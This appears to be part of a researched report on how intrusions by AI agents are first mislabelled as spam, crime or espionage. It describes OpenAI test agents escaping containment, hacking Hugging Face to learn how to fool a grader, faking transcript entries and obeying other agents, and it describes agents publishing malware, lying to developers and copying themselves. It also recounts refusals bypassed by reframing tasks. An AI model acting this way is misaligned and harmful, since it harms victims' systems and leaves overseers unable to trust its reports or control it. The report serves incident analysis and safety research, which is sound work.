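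Inside OpenAI the agents also had something like a chain of command. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the agents found that they could create folders in Artifactory and read the names of each other's folders, so they used the names as messages. One agent handed out hundreds of tasks, about a tenth of all the assignments sent this way while it was active. Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, other agents took over as coordinators and told the rest to hold back, to go ahead or to take a particular part of the work.

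Agents often obeyed orders from other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not authorise this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent ran the code. An investigator who saw only these messages could have thought that members of a well-organised gang had written them.

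On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents that published a key, and 429 signed messages. OpenAI's agents had generated the keys themselves, so a signature could be traced only to another agent, whereas a valid signature in the Mozi botnet had pointed to whoever held its creators' keys.

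Hugging Face could not see the message board, but it could see the course of the attack, which looked conventional. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls it a classic pattern in which the agents set up command and control, explored the network, gained more access, copied the data and cleaned up after themselves. The volume of their activity revealed that they were agents. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which did not advance the attack.

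The timing could also have misled an analyst. OpenAI had restarted its tests on a Tuesday, and the agents happened to find a working method that Saturday, so most of the break-in took place over a weekend. An analyst might have assumed that a human attacker chose the weekend because fewer people would be watching. At about 01:30 UTC on the Sunday, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and activity against Hugging Face dropped. Wijk and colleagues think that some process at OpenAI probably shut the agents down, though they don't know why. From outside, the drop might have looked like an operator taking a break.

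Some of the agents that remained reacted in a way that would be odd for a person. When Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, one agent blamed the errors on maintenance or heavy traffic and decided to wait until the service recovered. A human hacker would probably have suspected sooner that Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion. But Hugging Face would have had trouble using this as evidence because, to the company, an agent that is waiting looks much like a hacker who has left.

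### Looking for the marking scheme

ExploitGym gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to get a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used that way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board.

When OpenAI (2026) first admitted its role, it said the models had been trying to steal the test solutions. Hugging Face gave the same explanation a week later. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts and came to a somewhat different view.

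Tens of thousands of agents took part in the test, and roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag, or answer, for any task. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They wanted to deceive the grader, so they needed to know how it worked, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find out. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

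The researchers looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 had expressed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was to learn about the grader for around 60% and to find solutions or records for around 30%. The earlier explanation was therefore more incomplete than wrong.

The agents turned out to have nothing to gain from leaving the test environment. OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so an agent that had calculated a flag could have submitted it and passed.

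The attack therefore had no beneficiary, human or artificial. An investigator who asked who would profit from stolen test material could still have listed plausible suspects, such as a rival laboratory or a researcher who wanted a better score. The list would have included the right kind of organisation, but for the wrong reason, because OpenAI wanted an accurate measurement and the attack spoiled it.

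The account of the motive is probably right in outline, but the percentages are less certain. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and the researchers could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. They did not check the figures on motives in detail. OpenAI also had the right to remove confidential information from the report, but the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Wijk and colleagues add that their wish for companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of their decisions during drafting.

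Some of the transcripts were also inaccurate because the agents had altered them. Agents that expected the grader to read their transcripts had a reason to make them look better, and several worked together on a method. They broke out of their container and replaced part of the system that executed their commands, so that the transcript could show one command while the machine ran another. In one trial, the command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST".

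About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained faked entries of this kind. All the examples they found were small and obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated grader, not people. More skilful fakes would have been harder to notice.

OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the faked entries in the transcripts it gave to the researchers, unless the statement refers to different records. The fakes are too few to cast doubt on who attacked Hugging Face, since the messages, the stolen files and Hugging Face's own logs all point to the same attacker. But because of the fakes, an investigator can't treat an agent's transcript as a neutral record, as one might treat an ordinary server log.

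### The correct answer in June

OpenAI's staff had identified some of this behaviour weeks earlier. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which respond. Responders traced the sweep to the test and found that the agents were also using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

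The agents carried on until they overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. This time the responders found that the agents had taken it over. The responders shut it down, closed the hole, reported the flaw to the manufacturer and rebuilt the system, which also erased the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July the agents had internet access again and a new message board.

The June responders knew more about who was behind the activity than Hugging Face did in July, including which company's agents were involved and which test the agents were taking. Yet OpenAI let the agents continue, while Hugging Face, which thought it faced an unknown attacker, removed them, rebuilt its servers and informed the authorities.

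OpenAI has not explained the June decision in detail, but it says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise what the message board meant. Another likely reason is that agents are meant to hack things in ExploitGym, so hacking looked like a sign that the test was working.

Another, more general reason may be that people who are used to finding a human behind every attack can easily conclude that without a human attacker there is no attack. People who think this way would be reassured to trace the activity to a test. The responders should have asked whether the agents were still within the limits of the test, and they already had evidence that the agents were not.

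OpenAI has since changed its procedure. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity, without having to find a culprit first. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### An owner that could switch the agents off

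After OpenAI admitted its role, some of the press went to the other extreme. The next day, for example, Fatimah (2026) published *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. "Rogue" is fair if it means that the agents disobeyed their instructions, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that nobody could control the agents.

OpenAI developed the models, started the test and ran the agents on its own computers. It meets the definition of an operator because it could have stopped the agents at any time, although it was not directing them and for most of the period did not know what they were doing. The weak presumption, that people caused the activity, is true here. The strong one is false on both counts, since no person steered the attack or gained from it.

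Because the agents had an owner, there was also someone to hold responsible. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged the company under the US law against computer intrusion, and how the case differs from the Morris worm. One difference is that Morris released his program on purpose, whereas OpenAI had made a poor attempt to contain its agents.

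The more important difference for defenders is that OpenAI could stop its agents, whereas Morris could not stop his worm. When OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they ended the test, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model. Staff had reported on 23 July that everything running on that family of models was shut down, but six days later they found another version still in use.

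The activity could pass, in a limited way, from one set of agents to the next without anyone planning it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a stolen signing key and some code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. A later group of agents also found the message board and began signing their messages as earlier agents had. But OpenAI started and paid for every new agent, so when it stopped starting them, there were no agents left to use the keys and messages.

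## Other agent incidents and their first labels

Hugging Face recognised within days that its intruder was an AI agent, but guessed wrong about where the agent came from. In smaller incidents, people who came across agents took them for spam, a conventional security problem or a human hacker. In February 2026, many people thought an agent was acting alone, but it turned out to have an operator. The table compares five incidents by their first label, which is what someone took the activity to be before better evidence came in.

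| Incident | First label | Who applied it | What corrected it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSEWiki, May to July 2026 | Spam | A moderator | Outside researchers read the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI then admitted that the agents were its own | Three months |
| ROME, 2025 | Conventional security incident | The team training the agent | The team matched the alerts to its training records | Several training runs |
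| Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | Routine test runs | Anthropic | Anthropic searched its old transcripts | About seven months in the slowest case |
| The AI Security Institute's tests, July 2026 | A human hacker | A student | The institute contacted the student | Less than two weeks |
| Matplotlib, February 2026 | An agent acting alone | Many commentators | The operator came forward | Later the same month |

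### Spam on a dormant wiki

DSEWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that people had edited about 20 times in the decade before the incident. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that AI agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May 2026, and that a moderator noticed and cleaned up the "spam" on 2 June. The label was sensible because abandoned sites that anyone can edit attract spammers, who usually leave long lists of links.

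The agents had found the wiki useful for a test in which they had to look up answers on the web, usually to five questions in a row. Some of the time limits were very short. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 43 minutes, and after that about a minute per question. An agent that could read another's answer on the wiki had a much better chance of finishing in time. From 16 June the agents wrote to one another openly, and they made about 13,000 edits in a week.

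On 19 June an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. Some agents also impersonated the site's moderators. Ordinary spam software doesn't do this, and a moderator who studied the posts might have started to wonder about them, but someone deleting thousands of junk pages has little reason to read them.

The spam label lasted until late August, when a few researchers went looking for AI agents on the public internet. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports what they found. The researchers supposed that a developer might let its agents read the web but not write to it, and asked where such an agent could still write.

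Browsers normally use one kind of request, called GET, to fetch a page and another kind to submit something. OpenAI's test environment blocked nearly everything except GET, but some very old wiki software accepts edits through GET requests, written into the page address. The researchers asked Kimi K3, a language model, which kinds of software had this flaw, and its suggestions included early wikis. When they asked for examples, it named UseModWiki, which DSEWiki appears to run.

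Von Arx and colleagues recovered about 18,000 posts, most of them from DSEWiki. They had none of the agents' private reasoning, so they had to infer the owner from what the agents had left in public. TechSpot lists four kinds of evidence for the attribution and notes that nobody had independently confirmed it when the report came out.

The agents' account names were the most obvious clue. About half referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). This is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can choose such a name, and a language model may be wrong about which company made it.

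The posts also came from addresses in Azure, the Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI uses. Many other companies use Azure too, and some of the agents connected through Amazon's cloud, DigitalOcean or the anonymity network Tor. The fetch requests were more informative, because a person would have pressed the save button. Using fetch requests instead suggests a writer that could only fetch pages, which points to an agent in a restricted test but not to a particular developer.

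On 20 June one agent explained how to get around the restriction. Its web traffic passed through a filter that exempted Azure's storage service, so the agent gave a blocked website a false name that looked like an address at that service. Another agent reported success 14 minutes later. Only OpenAI could have compared the first agent's description with its network settings.

The visits from OpenAI were the strongest evidence that the agents were its own. Addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared in DSEWiki's public visitor log on 21 June. The agents, which had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days, stopped the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, the wiki had visits from 33 OpenAI-related addresses. If the agents had belonged to another company, OpenAI's staff could still have visited out of curiosity. But they would have had no way to stop the agents, so it would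 have to be a coincidence that the posts ended a day after the first visit.

OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own. The day after the report appeared, it referred to the incident as one "where our agents wrote to several internet sites", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity in Germany was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face, as the researchers also believed. The conclusion that OpenAI found the wiki in June and shut the agents down is still inferred from the visits and the timing. Reuters' sources said that officials had learned of the incident some weeks before September. The two accounts could both be true if the staff who looked at the wiki in June did not tell the people who later handled the Hugging Face breach.

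In either case, OpenAI knew before the public did. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the company did not mention the wiki in its technical report of 26 August or in its reply to a letter from Congress five days later. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DSEWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters after the disclosure that OpenAI had still not been in touch. An owner can therefore recognise its agents without disclosing it, and leave everyone else with the wrong label for months.

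### Sites that nobody has claimed

Once the report had shown people what to search for, volunteers found many more sites. Fortune counted at least 12 beyond the German wiki, including a school chemistry wiki and text-sharing sites. On 10 September, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) put the total at 14 or more and reported that most of them, so at least eight, had not been traced to any company. DSEWiki was still the only one that OpenAI had acknowledged individually. These counts overlap, so adding them would overstate the total.

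The untraced posts most likely come from OpenAI or another developer, because the agents behaved much like those on DSEWiki, but the similarity does not prove that every site had the same visitors. Agents from any laboratory that gives them read-only access could end up using the same trick, and so could an agent run by someone at home. For now the accurate label is "AI agent, owner unknown".

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites and on 5 October reported unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI was running. It also reported failed attempts to misuse Etherpad, a note-taking tool it hosts. Some edits were meant to turn a citation tool into a relay for fetching data from other websites, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*. Other agents used Etherpad to take notes on their tasks but don't seem to have coordinated there.

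Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that Wikimedia also thought traffic from these agents may have contributed to a partial outage in May. If so, it took five months to identify a possible cause. But the foundation's investigation concentrated on OpenAI's agents, which made it more likely to find them, and agents from other companies could have gone unnoticed in the same logs.

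### Owners that misread their own agents

In the Alibaba case, unlike in the DSEWiki case, the people who applied the wrong label had all the evidence they needed to correct it. The agent, called ROME, was learning by reinforcement: it attempted tasks, and training strengthened whatever earned a reward. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' paper about it, one program ran the training, a second ran the sandboxes where the agent could act, and a third passed text and results between the model and the sandboxes.

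The first sign of trouble came from outside this system, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the training servers for breaking security rules. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated this as a conventional incident, probably caused by a badly configured network or an intruder.

Only the second of these possibilities involves a human attacker, so the team was not simply presuming one, but neither included the agent itself as the cause. The alerts kept returning at irregular times across several training runs, which is hard to explain by a fixed error in the settings. The team compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the traffic occurred when the agent was calling tools and running code. Nobody had asked the agent to generate this traffic. In one instance, it opened a connection from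 an Alibaba server to an outside address, and someone could have used that connection to reach the server from the internet.

The developers could correct the label because they had both the firewall's alerts and the agent's records. An investigator at that outside address could not have compared the two. The traffic would have come from Alibaba Cloud, which rents computers to a huge number of customers, and a hidden tunnel combined with mining would have suggested a thief using a hacked server.

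The paper supports the claim that the agent mined cryptocurrency and opened the tunnel without instructions, and that its task required neither. It does not establish that the agent had a plan for the proceeds, although press accounts have made the episode sound like an escape by a machine that wanted money.

Anthropic also had full records of its Claude models gaining access to real organisations' systems during tests of hacking skill, but until July it had archived the transcripts as ordinary test runs. The July search found three intrusions but missed the one from January, because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of tests with internet access. Staff came across that set only while preparing material for METR.

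Anthropic found the intrusions in its own files and then notified the organisations affected. None of the four discoveries began with a complaint from a victim. If the victims had noticed anything, it had not led anyone to Anthropic.

In one group of test runs, a model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, according to BTW Media. It had seen evidence that the system was real but carried on, sometimes reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. To the company, this would look like data theft.

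In another case, the model Mythos 5 read fictional instructions for developers that named a nonexistent software package. It wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and BTW Media reports that 15 real machines ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which automatically installed new packages to examine them. The hidden code collected passwords there, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

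Malicious packages are a familiar kind of crime, so an analyst at the security company would have had good reason to label this one as criminal. The analyst might then have asked who its intended victims were. Attackers often imitate the name of a popular package and wait for someone to mistype it, but nothing on PyPI could have revealed that this name came from a made-up document in a test.

### A hacker who was lying

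The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caused an incident that an outsider noticed and investigated, reaching a firm conclusion about who was responsible. In late July 2026, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for open-source projects to contribute to when he saw that a GitHub user called miraholt31 had proposed a change to a network scanner named myNetwork. He noticed that the change contained hidden code for installing malware and posted a warning.

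The user replied that the change was harmless. A second user, supposedly a German engineer called Lena Brandt, agreed and claimed to have reviewed the code. Demir began to doubt himself, but he ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help analyse it and concluded that he had been right. The owner of myNetwork rejected the change.

Demir thought he had caught a human hacker until AISI told him that both accounts belonged to an AI agent it had been testing. He told Reuters (2026) that he had taken it for a human "because it was clearly lying to me". He had thought an AI would not lie to real developers. This is a clear case of the presumption because he explained his reason for it. That reason was out of date, since the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, had edited its earlier code to look harmless and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing.

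Demir's technical judgement was correct throughout, and he was right to sense that something was pursuing a goal and adapting to what he wrote. His only mistake was to assume it was a person. This did no harm, because the right response to malicious code is to refuse it whoever wrote it. The same assumption would have been worse for a police investigator, who would have searched through Tor for the people behind miraholt31 and Lena Brandt and found nobody by either name.

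The agent's motive would have been equally hard to guess. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the agent's task was to break into a simulated network. The developer of myNetwork happened to have an email address at a web domain the agent had found in the records of its test environment, so the agent wrongly concluded that infecting the project would get it into the simulated network. An analyst who asked who would want to spy on myNetwork's users would not have discovered this motive.

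Shared accounts could also have misled an analyst. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to use its accounts. Later agents found the instructions and used the accounts. Anyone who saw the same accounts in several episodes would reasonably have inferred that one gang was responsible. The agents had one owner, but they were working in separate runs of a test, and nobody had planned their cooperation.

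AISI correctly identified the activity as its own agent's almost at once. On the morning of 28 July, its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, and within minutes the staff in charge of the test began reviewing the agent's activity. They treated the agent being AISI's own as a reason to act, and stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI's responders had also traced an alert to a test in June, but they let the test continue.

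The detection still came three days after the behaviour began on 25 July. AISI acknowledges in its *Incident Report* (2026) that general network monitoring caught the agent, rather than any system designed to watch the test. The institute then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and in several runs a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents deceive people in ordinary use.

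### An agent that turned out to have an operator

The Matplotlib case involved the opposite error. Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected code from an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent went through Shambaugh's past contributions and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness.

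In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described the piece as written autonomously by an agent "of unknown ownership". This careful wording left open whether the agent had an owner, but much of the discussion that followed treated it as acting alone. The circumstances encouraged this, as the agent was still active on GitHub and no one had claimed responsibility, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

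Later that month the operator, who had kept quiet until then, came forward anonymously. The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the article before it appeared. If that is true, the people who called the agent autonomous were right that it wrote the article without direction. But it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody was in charge, since someone had set the agent up and could have switched it off at any time.

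A few days of silence is very weak evidence that an agent has no operator. A person whose software has just embarrassed a stranger in public has a reason to stay silent, and is most likely to do so while the story is in the news. Commentators had treated the lack of a confession as if someone had searched for an operator and found none. Silence would be even weaker evidence in the case of the forty stolen accounts, where a confession would mean prison.

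The operator's account also has limits. The operator, who is anonymous, admits to running the agent but not to ordering what it did, and that is the version that carries the least blame. The account could be checked against the agent's logs, but the operator has them.

### How much five cases can establish

All of these agents had owners. Four incidents came from organisations that did not at first know what their agents were doing, and the fifth came from a person who stayed hidden. The cases therefore can't show that investigators have ever overlooked a population of ownerless agents. They do show that people get the first label wrong in both directions, but there is only one example of the error that matters most to commentators, and it was made in public debate rather than by an investigator.

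Most of the wrong labels were based on appearances. Thousands of link lists on a dead wiki looked like spam, and accounts with human names that argued and lied looked like people. MJ Rathbun presented itself as an AI agent, and readers believed it so readily that they forgot somebody must have started it. This counts against the idea that people always see a human behind what they don't understand. If the agent at AISI had announced itself as an AI, Demir would probably have drawn a different conclusion from the same code.

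These five bad labels don't show that most first labels are bad. The incidents are known because something unexpected came out afterwards, whereas moderators correctly delete spam every day and nobody publishes a report about it. The collection also leaves out every agent whose wrong label is still in place, such as those that the volunteers would have found on wikis that have since deleted their history. The first omission makes wrong labels look more common than they are, the second makes them look rarer, and we can't tell from these cases which is larger.

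The evidence on how people corrected the labels is more consistent. Alibaba and Anthropic could correct them alone because they had the agents' records, but outsiders needed someone else to tell them. Demir learned the truth from AISI, and the readers of Shambaugh's blog learned it from the operator. The researchers who studied DSEWiki came closest to managing alone. They identified OpenAI from public data because the agents had posted thousands of messages under revealing names, on a site that happened to publish its visitors' addresses. It still took a statement from OpenAI to settle the matter.

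In all five cases, someone could eventually recognise the agent as their own. If the software on the forty accounts has no such owner, its first label could stay in the file indefinitely, because nobody would have the records needed to correct it.

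## How an ownerless population could be filed as crime or espionage

In every incident that investigators have fully explained, the agents had an owner or an operator. The evidence that a population could spread without one comes from laboratories, where agents have broken into machines, installed complete copies of themselves and had the copies attack the next machine. No published experiment has produced a population that finds its own victims on the open internet, covers its own costs and survives attempts to remove it.

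### What the copying experiments established

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran the most direct test of self-copying in spring 2026. For each run, Air and colleagues set up two separate computing environments on a server with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run language models. One environment contained the agent, and the other contained a website with a single security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, exploit it to get a login for the machine behind the website, copy the model weights and harness to that machine, and start the model there. A run succeeded if the copy answered questions.

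| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 |

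The Qwen models are open-weight, and the number at the end of each name is the size in billions of parameters. Some models often refused the task as unauthorised access, but the researchers could get around this by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety test. Anyone who has the weights can also train the refusals away. The open models usually failed after the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs in which it cooperated, but often couldn't start the copying or find its own files.

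The copies could also replicate themselves. Air and colleagues set up machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single prompt to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one. The agent broke into the American machine, installed a copy of itself and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy to the Indian one, each time through a different kind of flaw. The researchers stopped the experiment after these three break-ins, which took 2 hours and 41 minutes. An investigator in India would have traced the attack to a hacked server in Finland, and would have needed records from two more countries to find where it began.

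The conditions were much easier than on a real network. Each website had one simple flaw and no defences, and stored the machine's login details where a real website rarely would. The researchers prompted the agent to copy itself and named the target. Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could find servers that have suitable GPUs and that it can break into, which they think is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

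The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 applies only to the first generation of copies, because Claude was installing Qwen3.5-122B, a weaker hacker. Later generations would spread at Qwen's rate unless the copies could also steal access to Claude. But Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, managed only 6%, so these rates are probably too low for current models.

Xudong Pan's group at Fudan University in Shanghai had demonstrated self-copying earlier, but its agents already had access to the target machine and did not have to break in, as the university's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* explains. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 11 of the 32 systems tested set up working copies of themselves. Some of the models had only 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The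 university's page also describes an agent that learned during an unrelated task that people meant to shut it down, and began copying itself without being told to.

In 2026 the group began studying how AI systems break into computers. A June paper by Luo, Dai and colleagues, which *ATOBench* (2026) cites, examines the "autonomous penetration capabilities" of systems built on language models. In the group's recent experiments, models given a little prompting hacked into remote computers and copied themselves there to gain resources. Pan does not claim this proves that uncontrolled spreading is about to happen.

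*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is more sceptical. It rates the group's 2025 study as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate on their own. It rates RepliBench, a set of tests from the same year that scores the separate skills an agent would need to replicate, as weak evidence that they can't. Neither study shows an agent that keeps replicating while it has to acquire resources and evade detection.

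Two later experiments come closer to this. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an open-weight model that runs on a single GPU. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. It also used public security warnings to exploit three flaws that became known after the model's training ended.

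The researchers had planted common flaws in this network and deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. According to Import AI (2026), the worm detected about 80% of the vulnerabilities, exploited about 53% of those it detected, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where it got in. The copying relied on ready-made tools, so the 88% figure partly reflects the researchers' programming.

The other experiment, which Zhou and Freeman published in October, looked at much smaller models that could run on household devices such as Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, though in simplified tests that left out some security steps,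 according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their usual rate.

It is less clear whether agents would start copying themselves without being told to. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests up to 2025, but they also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harder version of this kind of test, in which an automated process regularly shuts down some of the agent's services to free up resources. An ownerless population could therefore start from an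 agent that was doing ordinary maintenance and had no wish to escape.

### What a population needs and who would notice

To last for months, an ownerless population would need computing power and a way into new machines. Depending on how it operated, it might also need money, a way for its copies to coordinate, and people to do what software can't. Meeting each of these needs would leave a record with somebody. The table is based on these needs and on how similar crimes are discovered, not on an observed case.

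| Need | Record it would leave | Who would get the report | Label that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Stolen cloud accounts, hijacked GPUs, stolen keys to a rented model | The cloud company or model provider | Account theft or cryptojacking |
| Money | Mining income, proceeds of fraud, payments for servers | A bank or cryptocurrency exchange, then the authorities | Fraud or money laundering |
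| Access | Logins with stolen or reused passwords | The victim's security team | Crime or espionage, depending on the victim |
| Coordination | Shared files, messages, regular traffic between infected machines | A security company or the platform that carries the messages | A botnet with a command server |
| Human help | Job adverts, chats, payments to hired workers | A freelance platform, a bank or the local police | Recruitment of money mules |

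*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists three ways agents could get computing power to run more agents: stealing customers' access keys to a rented model, hijacking computers and installing an open-weight model on them, or copying their own weights to outside servers. The paper treats cryptojacking, in which hackers secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, as a precedent. Cryptojacking is also the label a cloud company would be most likely to give the agents' activity. The company would see a sudden jump in a customer's bill, close the account, perhaps refund the customer, and have little reason to ask what else the software had been doing.

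Agents with stolen keys would leave their clearest trace with the model provider. The copies in *Personality Self-Replicators* would probably run at first on one of the leading commercial models. The model's provider could learn much more from their prompts than the hosting company could from its bills, but it would first have to pick out those prompts from everyone else's.

How much money a population needs depends on where it gets its computing power. According to Air and colleagues, a GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $700 to $1,500 a month. A hundred copies on rented GPUs would therefore need roughly $70,000 to $150,000 a month, and a fraud investigator would not be surprised to see a gang earn that much. Copies on hijacked GPUs need no money. Guan and colleagues make this point about the attacker, who pays nothing for each further infection, but it also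 applies if no attacker remains.

Stolen passwords would cast suspicion on people who had nothing to do with the attack. When an agent logs in with an employee's password, the log contains the employee's name, so the security team will probably investigate that person first. Once the employee is cleared, the team will look for whoever stole the password, and may well find the password in a collection that thousands of criminals have downloaded.

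A population's coordination could look like central command even if no copy was in charge. In Guan and colleagues' worm, devices too weak to run the model sent their queries to an infected machine with a GPU, which returned instructions for what to do next. An analyst would see dozens of machines contacting one server and acting on its replies, as in a conventional botnet. But the server would be another victim's machine, and other infected machines with GPUs could do the same job.

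Hired workers would provide the most convincing evidence of a human operator. An agent might pay people to pass an identity check, lend it a bank account or collect a parcel. If police questioned them, they would truthfully describe an employer who wrote friendly messages, paid on time and never agreed to a video call. Recruiters for criminal gangs behave the same way, and the workers would probably believe they had dealt with one.

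These reports would go to different organisations, most of which would have no reason to share them. Even collecting them in one file might not help much, because a criminal gang also needs computers, money, passwords, communication and helpers. The complete set of records would make the supposed gang look larger and better organised.

### One population, two wrong verdicts

Suppose the forty stolen accounts do belong to an ownerless population, but none of the investigators knows it. The population began as a few agents that a start-up used to keep its website online. The start-up went bankrupt, and the agents kept copying themselves onto any machine they could reach. Some copies now run on the stolen accounts, and others on GPU servers they hijacked from companies.

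In the fourth week, coins start to move out of the previously untouched wallet. Some go through an exchange to pay for rented servers. Others go to two people, hired online, who have opened more cloud accounts in their own names. The exchange reports the payments, and the cloud provider reports the accounts. The fraud squad then discovers that all the new accounts share the same unusual browser settings. It concludes that an organised gang is responsible, with at least a programmer, a recruiter and someone who handles the money.

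Every observation in the squad's file is correct, and the accounts really are under common control. The file lacks only evidence that someone has become richer. But gangs do reinvest, and investigators often can't find the profits until they have arrested someone, so the squad assumes it has yet to find the profits and sees no reason to doubt that there is a gang.

A company that makes satellite antennas discovers an intruder that has been in its network for two months. The intruder got in with an engineer's reused password, read internal documents, and exploited a flaw that had become public only a week earlier. It hasn't demanded a ransom, and nobody is offering the company's designs for sale. The intruder connected from a university server in a country that has spied on antenna makers before.

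The copy had taken over the GPUs that the company used for its simulations, and it was reading the documents to find more passwords. The university's server was an earlier victim. The company's analysts conclude that this is espionage, and probably the work of that country, because the target and the lack of profit both fit the usual rules for telling espionage from crime. Only a rival or a government would have much use for antenna designs. Skilled hackers also have to earn a living, so if they spend two months in a network without selling anything, somebody is presumably paying them. This reasoning about pay is sound for people but fails here because a software agent doesn't need a salary.

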